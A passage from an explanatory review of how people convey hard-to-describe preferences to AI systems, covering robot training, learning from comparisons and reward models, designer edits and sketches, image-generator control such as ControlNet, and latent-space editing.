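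The newer π0.7 model learned partly from recordings of π∗0.6 practising. Without further training on individual tasks, it matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that the dataset is so large that it is hard to be sure which tasks and combinations are new.

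Since October 2026, outside developers have been able to upload recordings from their own robots and adapt Physical Intelligence's latest models to them, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). This could let a café teach a robot to make coffee the café's way.

A robot's reliability depends heavily on how narrow its job is. Dong (2026), in a report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, cites a 99.99% success rate for robots from the Chinese company AgiBot on an electronics production line. Dong also reports an estimate by AgiBot executive Yao Maoqing that a robot that could do common tasks from open-ended instructions might require 100 million hours of data, and would then succeed 70% to 80% of the time.

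### Learning a writer's style from a few samples

A person who can't describe their own writing style can still supply a few emails they've written. Fine-tuning a language model on them is behaviour cloning for text, but with so few examples the model tends to overfit. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which gets more out of fewer than ten samples by turning them into comparisons.

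DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the samples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the method assumes that the person's version is better than any of them. Training makes the person's version more likely and the model's less likely. The improved model then writes new answers for new comparisons, and the process repeats. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair the person's text with the current model's, 20% pair it with an earlier model's, and 10% pair a later model's text with an earlier one's. A handful of emails can produce as many comparisons as training needs, without the person judging any of them.

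The researchers tested DITTO with 16 people, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each wrote four sample emails, two for each of two tasks. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, and they typically changed nearly half of it. They also wrote and refined their own prompts for GPT-4. Then, for two new tasks, they compared emails from five methods in pairs without knowing which was which. The methods won these comparisons at the following rates:

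| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the samples alone | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no customisation | 27.3% |

This is good evidence that samples can convey preferences that people fail to put into a prompt, because the judges were the people whose taste the model was meant to learn. DITTO also won with a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. But the study covered only emails, and both models are now old. Newer models may be better at picking up a style from samples in a prompt.

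A second test used seven texts from each of 20 authors, and GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average. For emails and blog posts, however, its lead over GPT-4 with samples in the prompt was not statistically significant. Samples beyond the first four helped only a little.

Later work has used far more text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) fine-tuned a model on authors' complete works. Expert readers strongly disliked the model's imitations when it was only prompted, but after fine-tuning, they preferred its imitations to those by trained human writers. Few people have written enough for a model to learn from them this way.

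DITTO's central assumption is that the person's own version is always the best one. This is false for someone who has good taste but writes clumsily, because training will push the model away from sentences they would have preferred to their own. Shaikh and colleagues prove that the model can surpass the demonstrator under certain conditions, but it still starts from what the demonstrator managed to write.

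## What do comparisons capture, and how many are needed?

A person who has good taste but writes clumsily can still pick the better of two drafts. Comparisons require only this kind of choice, so they suit people who, like the logo client, can recognise what they want but can't make or describe it. They also suit anyone who wants a robot to move in a way no human body can, since the movement is hard to demonstrate.

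In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons instead of numerical scores to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also tested which was easier to learn from, using error-free answers from a program. For simulated robots, reward models learned much better from comparisons, probably because the scores varied so much in size. For Atari games, neither was consistently better.

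### A backflip from 900 votes

Their best-known result involves Hopper, a simulated robot that is little more than a leg with three joints. The researchers wanted it to do backflips, but it was unclear how anyone could write a formula that rewards a good one. They used a loop of three steps instead:

1. The robot acts in the simulation, and training adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts. At first it moves at random.
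2. The software takes two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says they can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on all the votes so far. It gives each moment a reward, adds these up over each clip, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the vote. It assumes that 10% of votes are random, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is easy.

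The steps run at the same time, so the attempts the person judges get better as the robot learns. After 900 votes, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

The method is economical because people judge only a small fraction of the robot's behavior, under 1% in these experiments, and the reward model scores the rest. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

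It is less clear how much of this was tacit. "Do a backflip" is a simple instruction, and the votes showed which clumsy attempts came closer to one. In most of the other experiments, contractors followed written rules. For ordinary hopping, they had to prefer whichever robot moved further right and use height to break ties. Rules like these let the researchers measure success, but they also meant that the votes expressed a goal somebody had already put into words.

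Even so, voters sometimes conveyed more than the official goal. In the driving game Enduro, an agent scores by overtaking cars, which rarely happens by chance. Voters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their votes beat one trained by a similar method on the game's own score.

### Counting the flips

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) later taught Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. The reward model in the original backflip experiment scored each moment only by what the robot was doing then. A robot upside down in mid-air may look the same during its first rotation as during its second, so such a reward can't count flips.

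Kim and colleagues gave their reward model a memory. It scores a clip as:

clip score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Here H is the number of moments in the clip. The reward r at each moment depends on everything in the clip up to that point, and the weight w, which depends on the whole clip, sets how much that moment counts. Hopper learned the double backflip with this model but not with a memoryless one. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 900 votes to 300, because Hopper also explored on its own before the voting started, and the training reused old experience.

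The weights reflect how people judge a performance, where one fall can matter more than everything else. In a maze task, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot made a crucial turn or flipped onto its back. A program that voted for whichever robot was nearer the goal did not take the flips into account. Memoryless reward models did worse on human votes than on the program's votes in both the maze and the walking tasks, so a method that works well with simulated voters may work less well with real ones. The human voters in this study were the researchers themselves.

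### Choosing which pairs to show

Many pairs barely improve the reward model, because it can already predict the vote. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models on different samples of the votes and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) suggests this happened because pairs chosen for maximum disagreement often look identical to people. Its remedy was to let people skip hard pairs and to include more random ones.

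*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge. Suppose the car has only narrowed the answer to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split this range most evenly, but no passenger could feel the difference. One widely used method of choosing questions has an even worse flaw. The paper proves that, by the method's own measure, no question is better than one that offers the same option twice, because the robot can't predict the answer.

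They instead choose the question with the highest value of:

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own expected uncertainty

Both uncertainties are in bits. For 24.9 against 25.1, the car can't predict the owner's answer better than chance, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The owner would also be guessing, so her uncertainty is 1 bit too, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the car instead asks about 22 against 28, and the owner would give the answer that fits her taste 95% of the time, the car's uncertainty is still 1 bit but hers is only about 0.29 bits, so the gain is about 0.71 bits.

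People who answered both kinds of question found the ones chosen by this formula easier. In two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The formula also provides a stopping rule. If the designers assign a value to the person's time, the robot should stop asking once no question is worth the time it would take.

Bıyık and colleagues also recommend starting with a demonstration and then asking questions. They prove that, under their assumptions, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because the robot can use the demonstration to design more informative questions. In simulations, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations were worse than one for a robot arm that was hard to control, because poor demonstrations gave the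 robot a confident but mistaken starting point.

Fifteen people then tried the combination on a real robot arm. Each person trained the arm once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the arm did the task better after the second kind of training, and they preferred to train a robot that way. They did not find it easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question.

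A robot can also learn which pairs people find hard to judge. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) train a second model on the pairs that people could not choose between, and use it to favour clearer ones. They also train a new walking policy from scratch after each round of votes, because successive versions of a single policy tend to move alike. Comparing separately trained policies gives people more visible differences to judge.

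*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets people choose which comparison to answer. The software shows a person two pairs, and the person says which pair is easier to judge and then votes only on that one. This spares people the harder choice and also shows how strong a preference is, which an ordinary vote does not. If a client finds it easier to choose between logos A and B than between C and D, the difference in value between A and B is probably larger.

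### Comparing whole groups

All these methods show people a few items at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets people see everything the robot has tried, with the clips arranged in a circular chart and similar behaviours next to each other. The user picks two groups, moves any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the groups contain eight clips and five, the software turns this judgement into eight comparisons between individual clips. Pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would produce 40, but policies trained that way often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

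Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning tried this system and ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each. The results were:

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

Participants also produced 86.7% more votes on average with groups than with pairs. The policies scored 60.9% higher, but pairs led to the better policy in three of the ten sessions, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance with so few people. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a 2026 announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes the improvement as "up to 60%" and notes the limited number of participants.

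A simulation with artificial users found a similar gain of 69%, and this one was statistically significant. But when the researchers allowed every method the same number of votes, the advantage of user-chosen groups over pairs was no longer significant, so much of the benefit seems to come from collecting votes faster. Participants found the group system more tiring, and the researchers advise against showing more than about 200 clips at once. All participants worked from the same written rule about moving right, so the study tested how efficiently people could convey a goal they had been given. Seeing the whole range of clips might help even more when people are still forming a preference, which this study did not test.

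### How many votes are enough?

The number of votes depends mostly on how much the model still has to learn:

| Study | What the votes taught | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | How to weigh four known features of driving, after one demonstration | 10 |
| Kim and colleagues | A double backflip | 300 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks, nearly as well as the true reward did | 700 for each |
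| Christiano and colleagues | A backflip | 900 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games, with mixed success | 5,500 for each |

The driving example needed so few comparisons because the designers had already named the features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and only the weights had to be learned. The comparisons also came from a simulated person. A preference that is hard to put into words usually comes without such a list, so the reward model has to learn the features as well, which takes hundreds or thousands of comparisons even for a simple robot.

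The number of votes also depends on what counts as one. Kompatscher and colleagues also taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 votes, but these came from group judgements that took only 34 minutes. For most projects, the time people spend is a better measure of effort than the number of votes.

### Turning votes on images into a score

Images are much more varied than a hopping leg, and they require far more votes. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected choices from people who typed in their own prompts and picked between the resulting images. It used these choices to train PickScore, a model that estimates how satisfied a user would be with an image for a given prompt. PickScore predicted people's choices better than any other publicly available scoring model at the time.

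A newer model comes from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, who trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. A network that can process both images and text reads the prompt and the picture. Instead of producing one score, it produces an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, that expresses how unsure it is. The predicted chance that people prefer image 1 is the Bradley-Terry probability, averaged over all the scores the two images might have:

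P(1 beats 2) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), with r₁ drawn from N(μ₁, σ₁) and r₂ from N(μ₂, σ₂)

N is the normal distribution, or bell curve. If image 1 scores one point higher and neither score has any uncertainty, the model predicts that image 1 will get 73% of the votes. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction drops to about 68%. The model can therefore predict a closer vote on pairs that are hard to judge, so an odd vote on one of them distorts the scores less.

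The simplest way for developers to improve an image generator with the score is to generate many images and keep the best. Ma and colleagues run the prompt through several generators, choose the generator with the highest average score, and then keep the best images from further batches.

Another way is to search for a better starting point. Most image generators are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Software can calculate which small changes to the noise would raise the score of the finished picture, make those changes, and repeat. This leaves the generator unchanged.

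Developers can also retrain the image generator. One method treats each step from noise to picture as an action and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring sequences of steps more likely. Errors in the score matter more as any of these methods optimizes for it more strongly, and image scores are known to become unreliable under heavy optimization.

### Right votes, wrong reasons

A vote shows which clip a person prefers, but not why. Suppose an owner always prefers clips in which the tea-carrying robot keeps away from the laptop, and in those clips the arm also happens to move slowly. A reward model can predict every vote by rewarding slowness, much as the driving network predicted braking from the dashboard light, and more clips of the same kind won't expose the mistake. A policy trained on this reward may learn to move the arm slowly right over the laptop.

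Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their reward models predicted new votes with very little error, but the policies trained on them performed poorly. Training pushed the policies into situations unlike any in the voting data, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, mistaken votes and missing information about the situation made the problem worse. A reward model's accuracy on votes is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what people care about.

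Votes also cover only behaviour that people have seen. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting votes only at the start of training, while the agent still played badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Votes collected throughout training can correct this, because people see the endless rally and vote against it.

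Image scores usually learn from a fixed collection of votes, so they lack this protection. Ma and colleagues note that earlier scores learned mainly from the output of older diffusion models. Those collections contained no high-quality photographs, so no vote in them could show that people preferred a good photograph to the best generated image. Ma and colleagues added nearly 58,000 photographs to set a higher standard, along with images from newer generators. A vote also can't record that both options are bad. The logo client could have ranked the ten rejected logos with perfect consistency without getting any closer to the eleventh.

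### Whose taste does the score describe?

Most image scores pool votes from many people. Suppose 60% of voters strongly prefer warm colours and 40% strongly prefer cool ones. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the 60–40 split as a mild preference for warmth, worth about 0.4 units of reward, though no voter has a mild preference. A generator that maximises this score will give everyone warm colours.

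Careful data collection can hide such splits. Ma and colleagues accepted annotators only if they matched a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% went into training. Average agreement in their dataset was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in its predecessor. This filtering makes the votes more reliable but also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ most. However, the dataset also includes choices that individual users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves.

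Experts disagree too. In *DesignPref* (2025), 20 professional designers compared generated interface designs, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with about a twentieth of the examples, models fitted to one designer predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on the whole group.

Models of different people's preferences can share most of their parts. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods. A model that can read images recorded which attributes appeared in each of 50,000 pictures, and a second network compressed the list into 50 dimensions. The researchers then trained a single evaluator for all users to score any image on each dimension.

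A user's reward for an image is a weighted sum of these 50 scores, just as the value of a rental home was a weighted sum of its features in the experiments on introspection. The software infers the weights from the user's past choices, so the user never has to state them. Each weight is a part shared by all users plus a personal part, and the method penalises large personal parts. The weights for someone who has voted only a few times are therefore close to the average user's, and they reflect that person's own taste more as the votes accumulate.

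Bai and colleagues tested this on 50 new choices from each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users, some of whom had only 11 earlier votes. The personal rewards predicted about 77% of the new choices, while using the same weights for everyone predicted 65% to 69%. When they adjusted a generator's starting noise to suit each user's reward, its images won 63% of comparisons with the ordinary generator's images.

Like the simulated driver, these users needed so few votes because the features were already in place. The 50 dimensions come largely from attributes that somebody had named. Votes on images also helped train the evaluator, so it may have picked up some qualities beyond the list. But a user who wants one particular half-smile can get it from a new set of weights only if some mixture of the 50 scores distinguishes that smile from others.

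## What do sketches and direct edits add?

A person who marks or changes a logo can show the model what is missing, while voting among ten bad logos can't produce a good one. Marking and editing take longer than voting, so they are only worthwhile if each response teaches the model much more.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study that compared four kinds of feedback from the same 21 professional designers. Their experience ranged from two years to more than 30.

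### Four ways to respond to a screen

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open language model that writes code, to generate web pages from short descriptions of apps. It made 32 pages for each of about 200 descriptions, and scoring software kept the best eight, which removed many obviously bad ones. Each designer then spent ten and a half minutes with each of four tools, in random order:

- In the ranking tool, the designer saw two pages and picked the better one. If both were poor, the designer picked the better starting point for repairs.
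- In the commenting tool, the designer typed a list of criticisms of one page.
- In the sketching tool, the designer drew boxes or points on a screenshot and attached a comment to each.
- In the revising tool, the designer changed the page directly in a design program.

Training required pairs of pages with one labelled as better. A ranking already has this form. For a revision, the researchers labelled the designer's version as better than the original. For comments, they gave the criticisms and the page's code to Qwen2.5-Coder, which rewrote the page, and labelled the rewritten page as better. They treated sketches like comments, but software first matched each box to the code for the part of the page it covered.

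Six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction, then looked at a sample of the pairs without seeing the labels and chose the page they thought was better designed. The results were:

| Tool | Training pairs | Time per pair | Researchers agreed with the label | Model trained on these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | No significant change |
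| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% | No significant change |
| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% | Improved |
| Revising | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% | Improved |

To get the results in the last column, Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of pairs. It scores a screenshot against the description of the app, and its training minimises this penalty:

penalty = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m)

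s₊ is the score of the better page and s₋ is the score of the worse one. The penalty is zero when the better page leads by at least the margin m. Each reward model then scored about 400,000 new pages, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder to favour the highest-scoring page for each description over a random alternative. Six members of the team compared pages from the resulting models without knowing which model had made them. The model trained on sketches ranked first, but its lead over the model trained on revisions was not statistically significant.

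An existing scorer, UIClip, also influenced these models, alongside the designers' feedback. Each reward model started from UIClip, which had learned to recognise artificially introduced design flaws, and also trained on extra pairs that UIClip had labelled. Training on UIClip's scores alone had already improved Qwen2.5-Coder.

The reward model based on 181 sketches also improved two other coding models. After this training, one of them, Qwen3-Coder, beat GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. But even without the training, Qwen3-Coder beat the trained version of the older Qwen2.5-Coder. Using a newer general model therefore made more difference than training on the designers' feedback, although the feedback improved both models.

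### Why 181 sketches beat 1,063 rankings

The rankings were too noisy for their number to help. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a two-way label is right with probability p, it conveys this many bits:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A coin flip conveys nothing. If we treat the researchers' choices as the right answers, the totals are:

- Ranking: 1,063 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.2 bits
- Commenting: 152 × 0.015 ≈ 2.3 bits
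- Sketching: 181 × 0.054 ≈ 9.8 bits
- Revising: 64 × 0.207 ≈ 13 bits

Only the two tools with the highest totals improved the model. But the researchers' choices are not definitive. *DesignPref* found that designers have different tastes, so some of the apparent noise in the rankings may be personal taste.

The tools also produced different kinds of pairs. Two randomly chosen pages may differ in layout, colours, pictures and text at once. A page before and after an edit is mostly the same, which makes the designer's reason much easier to learn. This similarity also made the revisions easier for the researchers to judge, because they had to notice only whether a repair had helped. With the ranking pairs, they had to choose between two pages that had both passed the filter. The gap between 49.2% and 76.1% therefore reflects how hard the pairs were to judge as well as how careful the designers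 were.

Edits also reduce conflict in designers' feedback. Wu and colleagues describe a checkout page on which the total cost is hard to find. One designer might highlight the total in colour, while another might move it to an emptier part of the page. Both edits teach the model that the original was worse. If the designers had ranked the two solutions instead, their rankings would have conflicted.

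The designers' familiarity with revising may also have helped. They estimated that they spent 33% of their working time on tasks like revising and 9% on tasks like ranking.

### How much the Apple study can support

The "sketches" in this study were marked regions with short comments, not drawings. The comments averaged 42 characters, compared with 87 in the commenting tool. The study therefore tested whether written comments are more useful when designers can also point at the design. They probably are, because designers who could point tended to write specific requests such as "make this text larger", while those who could only type made broader criticisms such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy". A language model can carry out the specific requests much more easily.

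But the evidence that pointing improved the labels is weak. The researchers made 695 judgements. If they divided these about evenly between the tools, the gap of six percentage points between sketching and commenting could easily be due to chance, though the 27-point gap between revising and ranking could not. Stronger coding models might also make better use of broad comments than Qwen2.5-Coder did, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

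All the designers worked at one company, and each session lasted about an hour. They criticised machine-made pages they had no stake in. The judges came from the research team, so their taste may differ from that of ordinary users. The rankings might have worked better if the software had chosen informative pairs, as in the previous section, instead of random ones.

The study also evaluated only screenshots, which can't show whether a search box works. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 people doing tasks on 200 working, generated websites. The participants then reviewed their recordings and wrote down any problems. Separately, the AI model Gemini 3.8 watched the recordings and listed problems, including signs of confusion. The researchers also collected criticisms from an AI agent that used the sites and from another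 that only read their code.

A coding agent repaired the sites according to each list of problems. The researchers then traced every changed line back to the step at which the original model had written it, and corrected that step in the record. This gave the model examples of building the better site from the start. After training on these examples, two models built 14 new sites, and an AI agent tried to complete 184 tasks on them. It succeeded at these rates:

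| Source of the criticisms | Inkling-Small | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| AI reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| People's written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| AI using the site | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Recordings of people using the site | 84.8% | 90.8% |

Human judges also gave the highest ratings to the models trained on recordings, though the differences were within the margin of error. The recordings yielded 585 criticisms and the participants wrote only 341, so quantity may explain part of the difference. But the criticisms also differed in emphasis, with problems with search and its results making up about 26% of those from recordings and 15% of the written ones.

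This suggests that use reveals some preferences that people don't report afterwards. Gemini put these preferences into words, so they did not resist words altogether. In Collins's terms, some of this knowledge was probably relational, and an observer could state it even though the user had not.

Designers can also keep giving feedback while a generator is in use. *GUIDE* (2026) found that ongoing feedback made generated interfaces conform better than setting up the generator once from existing design files. Its scoring model improved as designers' choices accumulated, but in the more realistic of two tests it predicted only 64.7% of pairwise choices.

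### Learning from edits to text

People already edit much of what language models write for them. Someone who deletes the exclamation marks from every draft email gives feedback without any extra work. A developer can train a model to prefer the edited version to the draft, much as the Apple researchers did with web pages.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes a system in which a language model compares a draft with the user's edited version and writes a description of what the user seems to want, such as short sentences and a formal tone. The system adds this description to the prompt for similar tasks later, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. The user can also read and correct the description.

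The researchers tested this approach on two writing tasks, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for documents from different sources. The writing assistant did not know the source, so it had to infer the style from the document. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft met the user's preference and edited it only if it did not. The researchers added this check because GPT-4 always changed something when simply told to edit, even when the draft was satisfactory.

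Human editors may have a similar habit. A designer with ten minutes to make edits will probably change something on every page, whether or not it needs changing. This could be one reason the Apple researchers did not prefer the revision to the original in almost a quarter of their judgements.

The text experiment doesn't test whether edits convey preferences that resist words, because the simulated user's preference was a written description. If a writer's edits follow a rhythm that nobody can describe, a written summary of the edits will probably lose it. Training directly on the drafts and edited versions could preserve the rhythm, but it would probably need many more edits, and the user would have no summary to read and correct.

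What people leave alone is also hard to interpret. In terms of the choice formula, a person should edit a draft only when:

reward of edited version − reward of draft > effort of editing

An unedited paragraph may be exactly what the user wanted, or it may have a fault too small to be worth fixing. If a model treats every unedited paragraph as approved, it will learn to repeat small faults. The same problem arises when people correct a robot arm by pushing it, because they may not bother to push when the error is small.

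### Drawing for an image generator

A drawing can convey a layout or pose that would take a long paragraph to describe. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, a widely used way to give such a drawing to an image generator.

ControlNet leaves the original generator unchanged and adds a trainable copy of the part that encodes the unfinished picture. The copy also receives the drawing, and its output adjusts the original's. For each block of the network, the calculation is:

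y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here x is the block's input, c is the drawing in numerical form, and y is the block's new output. F(x; Θ) is the original block's output, with its parameters Θ held fixed. The copy's parameters, Θ_c, start equal to Θ and change during training. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers that start at zero, so at first the drawing has no effect and the generator works as before. Training gradually strengthens these connections without disrupting what the generator has already learned.

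Zhang and colleagues also removed half the text prompts during training, which forced the network to recognise objects from the drawing alone. The network usually failed to follow the drawings for several thousand training steps and then suddenly began to follow them.

Twelve people ranked images that five systems had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch. These two aims can conflict. Making an earlier method follow the lines more strictly raised its faithfulness from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its quality from 3.21 to 2.52.

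This conflict is worse for rough drawings. Bourouis, Bessmeltsev and Gryaditskaya (2026), in *SketchingReality*, point out that much research on "sketches" has used edge maps, which software makes by tracing the outlines in a photograph. Every line in an edge map is in the right place, which is rarely true of a person's drawing. They used sketches by people who had looked at a photograph and then drawn it from memory in a limited time. One person drew a field of grass as a single strip of vertical strokes. A generator that follows those strokes exactly will put grass only where the strokes are.

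Their method starts with a network that recognises which object each part of a sketch represents. It uses this information to adjust the generator's estimate of the noise in the unfinished picture:

adjusted estimate = estimate × (1 + S) + B

S and B are maps calculated from the sketch that can change the estimate by different amounts in different parts of the picture. The method makes this adjustment only during the first 10% of the steps, when the picture is mostly noise and its overall arrangement is taking shape. The generator then fills in the details without the sketch.

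Training such a system is difficult because no photograph matches a drawing from memory line by line. When Bourouis and colleagues trained ControlNet on these mismatched pairs of sketches and photographs in the usual way, its results got worse. For freehand sketches, their own method therefore checks the placement of objects instead of comparing the output with a photograph. It tests whether the generator is putting each object named in the text, such as a bear, in the area where the recognition network found it in the sketch.

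In one study, 23 people chose the image that better balanced realism with similarity to the sketch. They preferred the new method in 88.8% of comparisons with a ControlNet that used the same underlying generator, and the ControlNet in 10.0%. Against a ControlNet with a stronger generator, they preferred the new method by 54.4% to 32.2%, although its images looked slightly less realistic. The new method also scored higher than FLUX.1 Kontext, a general image-editing model from 2025, on automatic measures of realism and similarity to the sketch. Newer general models may interpret rough sketches better.

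The participants were judging other people's sketches, so they could not know what each person had meant to draw. But each sketcher had been trying to reproduce a photograph, so comparing the generated images with the original photographs provides an indirect check. On a measure of visual difference, where 0 means identical, the new method scored 0.739 and the ControlNet with the same generator scored 0.773, so the new method came only a little closer to what people had been trying to draw.

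### Drawing for a robot

A person can draw either the path a robot should take or the scene it should produce. *RT-Trajectory* (2023) used paths. A robot trained to follow written instructions for picking up and placing objects can't fold a cloth when asked, even if the arm movement is similar. A drawn path shows the movement directly, so the robot doesn't need to have learned the word "fold". With the same training data, the robot could perform a wider range of tasks from drawn paths than from instructions or photographs of the goal.

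In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) used drawings of the finished scene. They had about 80,000 recorded demonstrations but no matching drawings, so they drew 500 of the final scenes by hand and used these to adapt a network that turns photographs into line drawings. The network then drew the last frame of each recording, and the policy learned which actions lead to the scene in the drawing.

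When the instructions were clear and the table was uncluttered, the robot did about as well with drawings as with words or photographs. When the instructions were ambiguous or distracting objects were nearby, human raters scored its results with drawings roughly twice as high. In scenes with distracting objects, drawings scored 1.63 times as high as photographs for the positions of objects and 1.5 times as high for doing the right task. A person making a drawing can leave out irrelevant objects that a photograph would include.

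These results show that drawings are convenient, but the preferences involved could have been put into words. Sundaresan and colleagues give the example of laying a table, where a user could ask for the fork to be two centimetres to the right of the plate. Such an instruction is tedious to write but not hard to think of. A drawing would be more useful to someone who recognises a well-laid table but has never thought about the distances.

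*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses drawings to replace some of the demonstrations. It trains a network to turn flat drawings of a path into three-dimensional movements. The robot carries out these movements to produce its own demonstrations, learns to imitate them, and then improves through reinforcement learning. It reached about 96% of the performance of a system that learned from remote-control demonstrations, which is impressive given how little effort a sketch takes. But a line on a picture doesn't show how fast to move or how firmly to grip, so a drawing probably loses much of the style that a full demonstration conveys.

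Depth is a problem for the person drawing as well as the robot. *L2D2* (2025) compared several ways of teaching a robot arm to lift a block and push a bowl. One method required people to draw each path twice, once for each camera, and the researchers suspect that people found it hard to picture the same movement from both angles.

Robots can also produce sketches. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a robot model reasons about a task, draws a sketch of its plan, and then acts. A person could in principle check and correct this sketch before the arm moves, which would require less skill than drawing one from scratch.

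### Which lines does the person mean?

A system that receives a sketch has to infer which features are deliberate. If a person draws a dog with very short legs, they may want a dachshund, or they may have drawn the legs badly. Text can settle some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues show that when the prompt doesn't name the object, ControlNet interprets an ambiguous shape on its own.

Making a system more tolerant of rough sketches can make it less accurate with precise ones. Bourouis and colleagues trained one version of their method only on computer-made sketches that matched photographs exactly, and another on a mixture of these and freehand sketches. The mixed version did better on freehand sketches but worse on the exact ones, where its output differed from the photograph by 0.484, compared with 0.423 for the first version. A professional illustrator who intends every line may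 therefore get worse results from a system designed for people who can't draw.

ControlNet has a setting for how strongly the drawing affects the image, but it applies to the whole drawing. Someone who wants a particular half-smile might draw the mouth carefully and the hair carelessly. A strong setting would reproduce the careless hair, and a weak one might change the mouth. People often deal with this by adding arrows or notes, but Sundaresan and colleagues assumed that the drawings given to their robot would contain no written notes or scribbles.

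Sketches are also limited by the user's drawing skill. The difference between the right half-smile and a smirk may be smaller than the errors an untrained person makes in drawing it, so no method of interpretation can reliably recover the intended expression from a single sketch. A person who can't draw would probably do better to circle the mouth, ask for several versions and choose one.

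## Can people steer a model's internal representation instead of describing what they want?

Someone who circles a mouth in an image and asks for new versions still depends on whatever smiles the generator produces. A slider that changed only the smile would let them move gradually from a frown to a grin and stop at the right point. Such sliders change numbers inside the model, so the person doesn't have to describe or draw the smile they want.

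### Moving a face through latent space

An image generator can represent each picture as a list of numbers, called its code. The code is a point in latent space, and the generator can turn any point into a picture. Much of this research uses StyleGAN, a face generator whose codes contain 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose a face has the code z = (−1, 0.5, 2), and faces smile more as their codes move in the direction d = (0.8, 0.6, 0). To add a smile, the software adds the two:

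z + d = (−1 + 0.8, 0.5 + 0.6, 2 + 0) = (−0.2, 1.1, 2)

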